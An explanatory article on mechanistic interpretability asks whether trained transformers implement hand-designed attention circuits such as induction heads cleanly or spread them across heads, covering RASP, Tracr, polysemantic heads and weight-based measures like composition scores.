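# Do trained transformers learn clean versions of hand-designed attention circuits, or spread them across heads?

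## What is a hand-designed attention circuit?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which can number in the billions. An automatic training process, rather than a person, sets them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work backwards from the trained weights to a description of the computation, much as an engineer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

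A hand-designed attention circuit is a set of weights that a person writes to carry out a known computation, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word that followed it. In such designs, each attention head (the unit that moves information from one place in the text to another) has a single job, and separate kinds of information are stored in separate directions. Interpretability researchers use the same vocabulary for trained models, with terms such as "previous-token heads" and "induction heads". How well this vocabulary fits depends on how closely trained weights match the designs, and judging that requires a design in full detail.

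### The parts of an attention layer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and many models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then has one vector, and each layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one number per vocabulary token, and these numbers determine the prediction.

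A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. The copying behaviour described above needs only attention layers. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

Every layer adds to the same vector, so different messages stay separate only if they occupy different subspaces, or sets of directions. If two subspaces are orthogonal, a layer can write to one without changing what a later layer reads from the other. The coordinate axes of the residual stream have no special meaning. If you rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave the same. Room in the stream is limited, because all the layers share it and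 a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has four weight matrices, named query, key, value and output: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a score for each pair of positions,

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

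where $i$ is the position that receives information and $j$ is the position it might come from. The matrix $W_{QK}$ is the head's QK circuit. (Most implementations also divide the scores by a constant that depends on head size; one can fold that constant into $W_{QK}$.) A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

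The sum stops at $i$ because a language model may use only the current position and earlier ones. The weights are positive and add up to one, so a head always attends to something, even when nothing in the text is relevant. Finally the head adds to position $i$ the vector

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The QK circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit, which is the matrix $W_{OV}$, determines what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, since the head's output is a linear function of its input when the attention weights are frozen.

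Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and compensating in $W_K$ leaves the scores unchanged, so two heads with quite different query matrices may compute the same thing. Any comparison between a design and a trained head therefore has to use the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ rather than the four separate matrices.

The query and key matrices project the residual stream from $d_{model}$ dimensions down to a much smaller number, $d_{head}$, so $W_{QK}$ is a large square matrix with rank at most $d_{head}$. Rank is the number of independent directions a matrix uses. $W_{OV}$ has the same limit. A typical model in Elhage and colleagues' work had 12 heads of size 64, and therefore a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so each head could read from at most 64 independent directions and write into at most 64.

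The layer's output is the sum over its heads:

$$x_i \;\longrightarrow\; x_i + \sum_{h} h(x)_i.$$

Textbook descriptions tend to obscure this because they stack the heads' results into one long vector and multiply it by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into one block per head turns the product into the sum above. Later layers receive only the total, so they compute the same result whether one head contributes a vector or three heads each contribute a third of it.

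### An induction circuit for four tokens

The best-known attention circuit continues a repeated pattern. After A B ... A, it predicts B. It needs one head in each of two successive layers. A previous-token head in the first layer labels every position with the token just before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to the position whose label equals the current token, and copies the token at that position.

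Take a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, and sequences of at most four positions. Give the residual stream 16 dimensions and cut it into four blocks of four:

- the current token, with unit vectors $c_A, c_B, c_C, c_D$;
- the previous token, with unit vectors $b_A, b_B, b_C, b_D$;
- the position, with unit vectors $p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4$;
- the output, with unit vectors $o_A, o_B, o_C, o_D$.

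All sixteen vectors are orthogonal to one another. The embedding fills only two blocks, so a B in the second position enters the network as $c_B + p_2$.

The previous-token head attends by position alone:

$$W_{QK}^{(1)} = 20\,\bigl(p_2 p_1^\top + p_3 p_2^\top + p_4 p_3^\top\bigr), \qquad W_{OV}^{(1)} = \sum_t b_t\, c_t^\top.$$

The term $p_3 p_2^\top$ adds 20 to the attention score when the destination position is 3 and the source position is 2, and zero otherwise. With a gap of 20, less than one part in a hundred million of the attention goes to other positions. The OV circuit reads "current token is $t$" at the source and writes "previous token is $t$" at the destination.

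Position 1 causes a small problem. It has no predecessor and softmax leaves it no choice, so the head attends to position 1 itself and labels the first A as if another A had come before it. The induction head has to cancel that false label:

$$W_{QK}^{(2)} = 10\sum_t c_t\, b_t^\top \;-\; 10\sum_t c_t\, p_1^\top, \qquad W_{OV}^{(2)} = \sum_t o_t\, c_t^\top.$$

The first sum gives a score of 10 wherever the source's previous token equals the receiver's current token. The second subtracts 10 from the score for position 1. The OV circuit copies the source's own token into the output block.

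Now run A B C A and look at what the last position does.

| Position | Current token | Previous-token label | Score from position 4 | Attention at match score 10 | Attention at match score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A (false) | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0.00005 | 0.10 |
| 2 | B | A | 10 | 0.9999 | 0.71 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.10 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.10 |

The second A matches the label on B, so B receives $e^{10}/(e^{10}+3)$ of the attention, about 0.9999. The last column shows the result of replacing both tens in the QK circuit with twos. B then receives $e^{2}/(e^{2}+3)$, about 0.71, and the other three positions share the rest. This hardly changes the prediction. If the unembedding reads the output block and multiplies it by 10, the sharp version gives B a probability of about 0.9999 and the soft version about 0.99. Correct predictions are therefore weak evidence that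 a head attends as cleanly as the design does.

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition because the first head's output feeds the second head's keys. Each key carries information about the previous token, so a query for the current token matches the position right after that token's earlier occurrence.

The design produces a spurious output when there is nothing to repeat. At C, in third place, no label matches, so positions 2 and 3 tie and the head copies half a B and half a C into the output. The usual fix is to put a special start token in front of the text, with an empty current-token block so that copying it adds nothing. If the start token has a fixed score of 5, the head attends to a real match when there is one and to the start token otherwise. Position 1 can also attend to the start token without affecting the output, which makes the correction term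 unnecessary. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined in trained models similarly attend to the start token when they have no match.

Heads of size 4 are large enough for this toy example, since the first QK circuit has rank 3 and the other three matrices have rank 4. In a real model with a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens and heads of size 64, a head can't give each token its own coordinate, so it must compare tokens using compressed codes that overlap slightly. No trained language model could therefore reproduce the toy matrices exactly, and a fair comparison has to look for approximately the same structure.

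*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the same mechanism with general vectors instead of blocks of coordinates. The first head re-encodes the previous token's embedding as a different vector, and the second head matches against that vector. The model in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) is closer to the toy layout. It is a two-layer attention-only transformer with one coordinate per token and per position, and only four subspaces of its residual stream are ever active.

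The illustrated walkthrough *Induction heads* describes a second design for the circuit, based on Q-composition, in which the first head feeds the second head's queries. At the second A, the first-layer head attends to the earlier A and copies its position, "1", into a spare block. The second-layer head shifts that to "2" and attends to position 2, which holds B. This design requires moving position information between tokens, which is impossible in some architectures because they supply positions only to the query and key computations. According to the walkthrough, it also seems to form less easily in training. A check for only the first design could therefore find no match in a model that has learned the second one perfectly.

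### Writing circuits as programs: RASP and Tracr

Writing anything longer than two steps as matrices is tedious, so *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a small programming language called RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program manipulates whole sequences at once, starting from the tokens and their indices. It has three main kinds of operation. Elementwise operations change each entry separately and correspond to MLP layers. `select` compares every pair of positions under a yes-or-no condition and returns a grid of the pairs that pass, which corresponds to an attention pattern. `aggregate` uses this grid to average the chosen values at each position, which corresponds to what a head moves. RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

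The induction circuit takes four lines, in slightly simplified notation and with the rule that positions may only look back:

```
prev_head  = select(indices, indices, key == query - 1)
prev_token = aggregate(prev_head, tokens)
match_head = select(prev_token, tokens, key == query)
prediction = aggregate(match_head, tokens)
```

The two `select` lines are the two QK circuits and the two `aggregate` lines are the two OV circuits. The first position is no longer a problem, because RASP returns a default value wherever a selector picks nothing. When a token has several earlier occurrences, the last line averages over all their successors, which makes little sense for letters. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, wrote an induction function in a restricted dialect of RASP that uses the first occurrence instead. Their version has three attention-like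 lookups, one more than the circuit above. It shifts the sequence by one place, finds the index of the first match and then fetches the token at the index it needs.

Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many heads and layers a task requires, and left the production of actual weights out of scope. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied that part with a compiler that converts RASP programs into the weights of a standard decoder-only transformer (the type most language models use), minus its normalisation layers. It works in six steps:

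1. Trace the program into a graph in which each operation is a node.
2. Work out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are.
3. Translate each node separately. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks. Each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head, with the selector as its $W_{QK}$ and the aggregation as its $W_{OV}$.
4. Assign the pieces to layers so that each comes after whatever it depends on.
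5. Build the residual stream by giving every variable an orthogonal subspace of its own, for the full depth of the network.
6. Split $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ into query, key, value and output matrices and assemble the model.

Tracr resembles the worked example in several details, but it multiplies match scores by 100 by default, so its attention is far sharper than the toy head's. It requires a start token, which scores 50 when used as a fallback, halfway between a match and a miss. Tracr also restricts what one selector may do, because a single head has limits. A head can require two conditions at once if their score matrices are added. But Lindner and colleagues prove that if the two conditions use separate subspaces, no single head can give the right attention weights for "either condition", except for very restricted pairs of conditions.

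Lindner and colleagues describe the compiled weights as configurations that a model could in principle learn, though not necessarily realistic ones. RASP attention is all or nothing, whereas circuits in language models often only slightly raise or lower the probabilities of certain tokens. They call the hand-coded matrices unrealistic, and say the same of the alignment between variables and coordinate axes, which lets a person read the model's state directly from the residual stream. They treat the orthogonal subspaces as a matter of efficiency, because Tracr reserves space for a variable in every layer, even those that never use it, while real models store information more compactly and probably reuse dimensions.

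Axis alignment is only a cosmetic departure from realism, since a rotation removes it without changing the computation. Private orthogonal subspaces are a more serious idealisation, because the residual stream of a trained model is crowded. A third assumption, that each selector gets exactly one head, is not among the limits they list, though they say elsewhere that they wanted to preserve this one-to-one correspondence in the compiler. For anyone who hopes to read a trained model head by head, this assumption matters more than the other two.

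One of their experiments shows how easily training can change a design. They froze all the weights of compiled models and trained a single extra matrix that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training objective rewarded both correct outputs and agreement with the original model's state at each layer. A program that computes the fraction of earlier tokens equal to "x" shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. In an 8-dimensional version, the variables the program needed mostly kept their own dimensions, the unneeded tokens were no longer represented, and the position codes overlapped.

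The compressed version of a sorting program differed more from its original. It sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The original used a separate coordinate for each possible target position of a token, while the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single number. So the subspaces changed even though the training objective penalised change. The experiment could not show whether one head's job would also spread across several heads, because the heads were frozen.

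A transformer can hold such a circuit. For three of their harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues added a training term that rewarded attention patterns like the program's, and the transformers reached over 99% accuracy with patterns that looked similar to the compiled ones. Without the extra term, the resemblance appeared on only some tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that short programs in their dialect predict which tasks transformers learn in a way that extends to longer inputs, but they explicitly do not claim that the learned weights are close to the compiled ones.

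Ordinary training optimizes only for prediction quality, and it is an open question how closely the result resembles a hand-designed circuit. A trained transformer may carry out each step in one head and keep separate information in nearly orthogonal subspaces, or it may produce the same behaviour by splitting steps across several heads and using subspaces that overlap.

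## In what ways can a learned circuit differ from the design?

Researchers often ask whether a trained circuit is "clean" or "smeared", which combines several separate questions. One is how many heads carry out a single step, and another is how many unrelated jobs a single head has. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. All the main possibilities can occur in the four-token induction circuit.

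| Arrangement | How it would look in the four-token circuit |
|---|---|
| One head per step | The design: one previous-token head, one induction head |
| Redundant copies | Two second-layer heads that both match and copy all four tokens |
| Division of labour | One second-layer head copies A and B, another copies C and D |
| Polysemantic head | The induction head also follows an unrelated rule, such as "after D, return to the first token" |
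| Attention superposition | Two second-layer heads carry three computations between them |
| Spread across layers | Heads in layers 1 and 2 each write half of the previous-token label, and a head in layer 3 matches it |

A trained model can combine these differences, for instance when two heads share the induction step and one of them also performs another function. An induction head can also differ from the design because its attention is soft rather than sharp, even if it performs the whole step alone.

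### Copies and shares

Some of these arrangements are the same function written in different ways. Suppose the second layer has two heads, a and b, and both use the design's QK circuit, so they share one attention pattern $A$. Their combined output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}^{a} x_j + \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}^{b} x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\bigl(W_{OV}^{a} + W_{OV}^{b}\bigr)\, x_j.$$

The two OV matrices affect the model's output only through their sum. You can therefore add any matrix to one and subtract it from the other without changing the output on any input, as long as neither resulting matrix exceeds the rank limit of a head. This gives infinitely many equivalent ways to divide the sum between the two heads. $W$ is the design's copying matrix. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, B, after A B C A.

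| Head a | Head b | Both heads present | Without a | Without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.25 | 0.9999 |
| $\tfrac12 W$ | $\tfrac12 W$ | 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| copies A and B | copies C and D | 0.9999 | 0.25 | 0.9999 |
| $3W$ | $-2W$ | 0.9999 | less than one in a billion | over 0.9999 |

All four rows describe the same function, but ablation (here, deleting a head's output) gives very different results for them because it changes the network. In the third row, the result also depends on the test sequence. After B C A B the answer is C, and head b becomes the essential one. Someone who tested only sequences that continue with B would conclude that head b does nothing. Elhage and colleagues similarly warn that a head's weight for some token may be zero only because another head attends to that token and does the same job.

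The equivalence no longer holds when the attention patterns differ. Suppose head a looks for matches only when the current token is A or B, and head b only when it is C or D. In C D A C, head b attends to the D after the first C. Head a has nothing to match, so it spreads its attention evenly and copies half a C, a quarter of a D and a quarter of an A. The model still predicts D, but with probability 0.9994 instead of 0.9999. A start token would remove most of this noise.

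Heads in different layers can share a step in the same way. If a first-layer head and a second-layer head each write half of the label "previous token is A", a third-layer induction head receives the whole label. Unlike another head in the first layer, the second-layer head can read what the first-layer head wrote, so it could add only what is missing.

A learned circuit can also split a job across layers. Suppose a previous-token head copies the token information that a previous-token head in an earlier layer wrote at the preceding position. The current position then receives the token from two places back, although neither head attends that far. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, because the first head's output feeds the second head's values. They treat the pair as a "virtual attention head", whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV matrix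 is the product of their OV matrices.

### Changes of basis

Differences inside a single head can be equally empty. The compensating change to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ mentioned earlier is one example. Replace $W_Q$ with $R\,W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $R^{-\top} W_K$, where $R$ is any invertible matrix of size $d_{head} \times d_{head}$. Then

$$(R\,W_Q)^\top (R^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top R^\top R^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

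so the QK circuit is exactly what it was. In a head of size 64, $R$ contains 4,096 freely chosen numbers. The same trick works on the value and output matrices, with $R\,W_V$ and $W_O R^{-1}$. Two query directions that are orthogonal in one version of the head can be almost parallel in another version that computes the same thing.

Rotary position encoding, which many language models use, removes most of this freedom on the query-key side. It rotates each query and key by angles that depend on position, and the score becomes

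$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top\, \Theta_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j,$$

where $\Theta_{j-i}$ is a rotation set by the distance between the two positions. The change of basis now cancels only if $R^\top \Theta_{j-i} R^{-\top} = \Theta_{j-i}$ for every distance, which means that $R^\top$ must commute with all the rotations. The encoding rotates a head's coordinates in pairs, each pair at its own speed, so $R$ can do no more than rotate and rescale within each pair. A head of size 64 has 32 such pairs, and 64 free numbers remain instead of 4,096. The basis of queries and keys therefore carries some meaning in these models. The basis of values is as arbitrary as before.

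In a model without normalisation layers, the freedom to rotate the residual stream extends to any invertible matrix, so separate information need not sit in orthogonal subspaces. The directions for "current token A" and "previous token A" can be far from orthogonal without changing any prediction, as long as they are linearly independent so that later heads can separate them. Normalisation layers rescale each vector according to its length, which leaves essentially only rotations free, and rotations preserve angles. So in most real language models it makes sense to ask whether two subspaces are nearly orthogonal.

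Much larger differences can also leave behaviour intact. *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (Wen et al., 2023) shows that, in transformers for languages of nested brackets, one can nearly randomise a single layer's attention pattern and keep the network's function. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training reached vastly different solutions even under severe restrictions on the architecture. The paper concludes that claims based on inspecting individual heads or weight matrices can mislead. So a head that looks nothing like its counterpart in the design is weak evidence about the whole circuit.

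### When two heads are the clean solution

Some computations need several heads even when a person writes the weights. The clearest example comes from a dispute over one-layer transformers. Elhage and colleagues described one-layer attention-only models as ensembles of bigrams and skip-trigrams. A bigram predicts the next token from the current one. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". The QK circuit links A and B, and the OV circuit links A and C. They wrote that one can read the bigrams and skip-trigrams off the weights without running the model.

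Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected that this is false as a mathematical claim. When a head attends more to one token, it attends less to the others, so even a single head can combine earlier tokens in ways that no list of skip-trigrams captures. His example is a task with only four possible strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model gets the first three characters and has to predict the last, which is T if either the first character is A or the second is D, but not both. This rule is the logical function XOR ("exclusive or").

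Skip-trigrams cannot solve it. The current token is always Q, so each earlier token would add a fixed amount to the score of T relative to F. Call these amounts $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and let $k$ be the amount Q contributes. The strings ending in T require $a + c + k > 0$ and $b + d + k > 0$. The strings ending in F require $a + d + k < 0$ and $b + c + k < 0$. Adding the first pair gives $a + b + c + d + 2k > 0$, but adding the second pair gives $a + b + c + d + 2k < 0$.

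Shlegeris's solution has two heads. These are their settings when the current token is Q:

| Token attended to | Head 1: score | Head 1: writes | Head 2: score | Head 2: writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | – | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | – |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | – | −100,000 | – |

If the string starts with B, head 1 puts all its attention on B and writes nothing. If it starts with A, head 1 attends to the second character and writes the correct answer. Head 2 does the reverse. So for A C Q, head 1 writes T and head 2 writes nothing.

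No single head could do this. Its effect on T relative to F is an average of per-token contributions, weighted by attention. Each weight is an exponential divided by a common positive total, which can't change the sign of the result. The choice between T and F therefore again depends on a plain sum with one term per token, and the contradiction above applies. Two heads avoid the contradiction because each has its own total. So before calling a behaviour smeared because it uses two heads, one has to know how many heads a clean solution would need.

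One of the framework paper's authors replied in the comments and accepted the example. The author described the phenomenon as competition between skip-trigrams, and compared it to a protein with a high binding affinity blocking another from binding. In this comparison, a table of affinities is still correct, but a reader has to remember that the entries compete. The author had known about the competition but hadn't realised that it could produce XOR, and said that the paper's phrase "independent skip-trigram models" meant only that the heads are independent of each other. The paper does mention in a footnote that softmax makes attention depend on all the earlier tokens, but Shlegeris pointed out that it makes no further use of this.

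The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether tables of weights amount to an understanding of the model. Shlegeris held that they don't, because B's score of 100,000 in head 1 makes sense only when compared with the scores of C and D, and only if one knows which tokens occur together. He imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but, in computer code, attends to programming keywords and writes nothing. Someone reading its skip-trigrams one at a time would miss this change. According to the reply, an explanation tied to one kind of text can fail on other text, whereas the full table at least allows predictions about unusual inputs. By Shlegeris's reasoning, a trained head could match every entry that a hand-designed circuit specifies and still be turned off by a large score on a token that the design doesn't mention.

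### Several jobs in one head

A polysemantic head performs several unrelated jobs. The induction head of the four-token circuit becomes polysemantic with a small change to its QK circuit:

$$W_{QK} = 10 \sum_{t \in \{A,B,C\}} c_t\,(b_t - p_1)^\top \;+\; 10\, c_D\, p_1^\top.$$

When the current token is A, B or C, the head continues a repeated pattern as before. When the current token is D, the head attends to the first position and copies the token there. The matrix still has rank 4. The two rules don't interfere because they apply to different current tokens.

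*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-layer attention head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that appears to do three different jobs. Earlier work had found that the head helps to compute the width of the current line of text by attending from one newline to the previous one. On a broad sample of text, it also joins the two parts of years such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776", and links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each behaviour. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they note that a more direct test would be to split it into three heads and check that these reproduce the original.

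A head that doesn't fit its label may still have only one job. In the same discussion with Shlegeris, the framework author gave the example of a neuron labeled a golden-retriever detector that turns out to respond to floppy ears in several breeds. Luger and colleagues suspect that a head first studied on multiple-choice questions is a similar case, since it seems to pick out relevant content in many other settings.

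They also explain why polysemanticity means something different for heads and for neurons. An MLP neuron produces one number, which the layer multiplies by a fixed vector and adds to the residual stream. If the neuron responds to both poetry and dice, later layers receive the same vector in both cases and need other neurons' outputs to distinguish them. A head of size 64 can write into 64 independent directions. The line-width head reads different things from a "1", a word fragment and a newline, so it can write each result in a different direction, and later layers can distinguish the results without output from any other head. Luger and colleagues therefore say that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition.

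The claim about neurons depends on what "superposition" means. Luger and colleagues apply the word whenever a neuron needs others to disambiguate it. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, reserves it for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions (or, for attention, more than the number or dimension of the heads allows). On that definition a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition too. Chan's example is a small network that multiplies two numbers, which it can do through the identity

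$$xy = \tfrac14\bigl[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\bigr].$$

In one of Chan's examples, a network's neurons respond to mixtures of $x$ and $y$. They look polysemantic to anyone who expects one neuron for each, but the network has only two quantities to represent and plenty of neurons. Chan also uses the softmax competition in one-layer transformers to show that a network can look polysemantic for reasons other than a shortage of neurons.

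Chan's narrower definition has a practical advantage. Some rotation of the activations may recover each feature separately if there are no more features than dimensions, but none can if there are more, so a method that works in the first case will fail in the second. Chan conceded that he had not shown polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thought that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity researchers observe. The line-width head may be an example of polysemanticity without superposition, but Luger and colleagues have not determined whether it is also in superposition.

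### More computations than heads

By Chan's criterion, a step that occupies several heads is not necessarily in superposition. Suppose each head in the four-token circuit could carry only two numbers from one position to another. The copying matrix has rank 4, so no single head could implement it, but two heads with the same attention pattern could, with one copying A and B and the other copying C and D. The two heads would then share one computation, whereas superposition involves too many computations for the available heads.

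Attention superposition proper needs more computations than heads. Take three skip-trigrams that all start from A:

- after A ... B, predict C;
- after A ... C, predict D;
- after A ... D, predict B.

One head can't implement all three rules, because its OV circuit turns A into the same output vector whatever the current token is. Elhage and colleagues observed such errors in trained one-layer models. A head that supports both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also support "keep ... in bay". Two heads are enough to fix this, though the obvious remedy is one head per rule. Head a attends to A when the current token is B or D, and writes $3o_C + 2o_B$. Head b attends to A when the current token is C or D, and writes $3o_D + 2o_B$. Otherwise, each head attends to a start token and writes nothing.

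With the original circuit's unembedding, which multiplies the output block by 10, C scores 30 and B scores 20 when the current token is B, so the model predicts C. In the same way, it predicts D when the current token is C. When the current token is D, both heads are active. C and D score 30 each and B scores 40, so the model predicts B with probability 0.9999. Head a alone would have predicted C and head b alone would have predicted D, so the model follows the third rule only when their outputs are added. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* starts from the same condition, in which more skip-trigrams share a source token than there are heads, so the obvious solution is unavailable and a model may use superposition instead.

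How many computations this example contains depends on what counts as a single computation, and researchers have no agreed unit. One could count only two, one per head. Head a's rule would be "at B or D, promote C strongly and B a little", and head b's rule would be its counterpart. On that count, nothing is in superposition. Luger and colleagues use the term "attentional feature" for the hypothetical single-purpose unit, which they expect to look roughly like an attention head. The line-width head would contain three such features. Luger and colleagues suspect that some attentional features are spread over several heads, but know of no confirmed case in a real language model.

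*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small language model into rank-one pieces instead of treating heads as units. In the attention layers, these pieces typically span several heads. Redundant copies, a division of labour and attention superposition could all produce such pieces, so this result alone doesn't show which arrangement the model has learned.

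## How can a learned circuit be tested against a hand-built one?

Correct predictions can't distinguish the arrangements described so far, since all of them can produce B after A B C A. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) shows this with two RASP programs that detect an "a" immediately followed by a "b". One program checks the pair with a single joint rule. The other checks "the previous token is a" and "the current token is b" separately, then combines the results. Their compiled transformers agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of up to four letters, and only an intervention inside the network tells them apart. Interventions take a lot of work, however, so researchers often start with an easier method.

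### Attention maps

The easiest test is to plot where a head attends. For a candidate previous-token head, attention matches the design if the weight $A_{i,i-1}$, averaged over many texts, is near 1. But this tests only the QK half of the head. A head could put all its attention on the preceding token and still write nothing that later layers use.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts two experiments from 2019 that weakened the case for using attention maps as explanations. Jain and Wallace found attention patterns that differed dramatically from the learned ones but gave identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens that received high attention often had little effect, while removing tokens that received little attention sometimes caused catastrophic failures.

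A mismatch with the design is also hard to interpret. The bracket languages that Wen et al. studied have a well-known hand-designed solution, in which the second layer attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, as if reading the top of a stack. Their trained two-layer models reached at least 97% accuracy but typically didn't show this pattern. The paper's proof shows why they didn't need it. A completed pair such as "[ ]" should have no influence on later predictions, so the contributions of its two brackets have to cancel. This requires the gap between the two brackets' attention scores to stay the same whichever closing bracket the model attends from. Under mild conditions, this is the only constraint on the attention pattern, and even uniform attention satisfies it. In the experiments, models that came closer to this balance generalised better, but someone inspecting attention plots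 would be unlikely to look for it.

### Weights

A comparison of weights doesn't depend on a choice of example texts. Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly one head feeds a later one with a composition score. For K-composition, the score is

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the four-token circuit the numerator is 20 and the denominator about 57, so the score is 0.35. The corresponding score for Q-composition is zero, because the induction head's queries read only the current-token block and the previous-token head writes nothing there.

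A score of 0.35 for a circuit that works perfectly means little without a baseline, because the highest attainable score depends on how many directions the heads use. Two heads that share four equally strong directions score 0.5, while two that share 64 score 0.125.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose a measure that ignores the strength of each direction. Let the columns of $U$ be an orthonormal basis for the subspace that the first head writes to, and the columns of $U'$ one for the subspace that the second head's keys read from. The projection kernel is

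$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{head}} \cos^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces. It ranges from 0, when the subspaces are orthogonal, to $d_{head}$, when they coincide. For random subspaces its expected value is $d_{head}^2/d_{model}$. In the toy circuit chance would give 1 and the actual value is 3.2 out of 4. The missing 0.8 comes from the correction for position 1, which makes the keys read a position direction as well.

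The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose two heads of size 4 each give one direction ten times the weight of their other three. If all four directions coincide, the composition score is 0.97 and the projection kernel is 4. If only the strong direction coincides and the rest are orthogonal, the composition score is still 0.97, but the projection kernel is 1, the chance value in the toy model. So a high composition score can come from one strong shared direction rather than a broad connection, and the projection kernel can fail to detect that direction.

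Yamagiwa and colleagues tested both on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They scored all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, separately for the later head's queries, keys and values, and drew the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each of the three as edges. Their reference was the set of heads that earlier work had labelled on the indirect-object task, in which the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". They added high-scoring previous-token and induction heads to this set.

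The projection kernel's edges were concentrated among the labelled heads. Some ran from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, as in the hand-designed circuit, and others ran to the queries of the "name mover" heads that supply the final name. The composition score found fewer links between previous-token and induction heads. Its edges involved 16 labelled and 30 unlabelled heads, and often joined layers far apart. Across all pairs of heads, the two measures correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.89). Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, where a researcher would look for circuits, the correlations were only between −0.25 and 0.19.

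The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding labelled heads, where 1 is perfect. Since 36 of the 144 heads had labels, a random ranking should score roughly 0.25.

| Later head receives through | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Values | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.265 |

On this test the composition score does little better than chance. The projection kernel does better, but a similarity measure based on Procrustes distance beat it for values, reaching 0.428. The projection kernel also had the higher average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

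These figures measure agreement with labels from essentially one task, as Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge, and an edge between unlabelled heads may be a real connection that serves another task. The projection kernel's top 30 edges also omit some connections already known from the indirect-object task. For GPT-2 small, the random baseline has a mean of 5.3 and, by Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula, a standard deviation of only about 0.11, so modest departures from the mean look highly significant. They warn against using the baseline as a strict significance test, because even the weight pairings closest to random have a visibly different spread.

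In a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel was large for exactly two pairs of heads, each linking a different previous-token head to the keys of the strongest induction head. The composition score picked out only one of these pairs. The two previous-token heads could be sharing the first step of the circuit, but the overlap in weights shows only that a channel exists. Whether the heads pass along the same information or different information, and whether the model needs both, remains unknown.

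### Ablating heads

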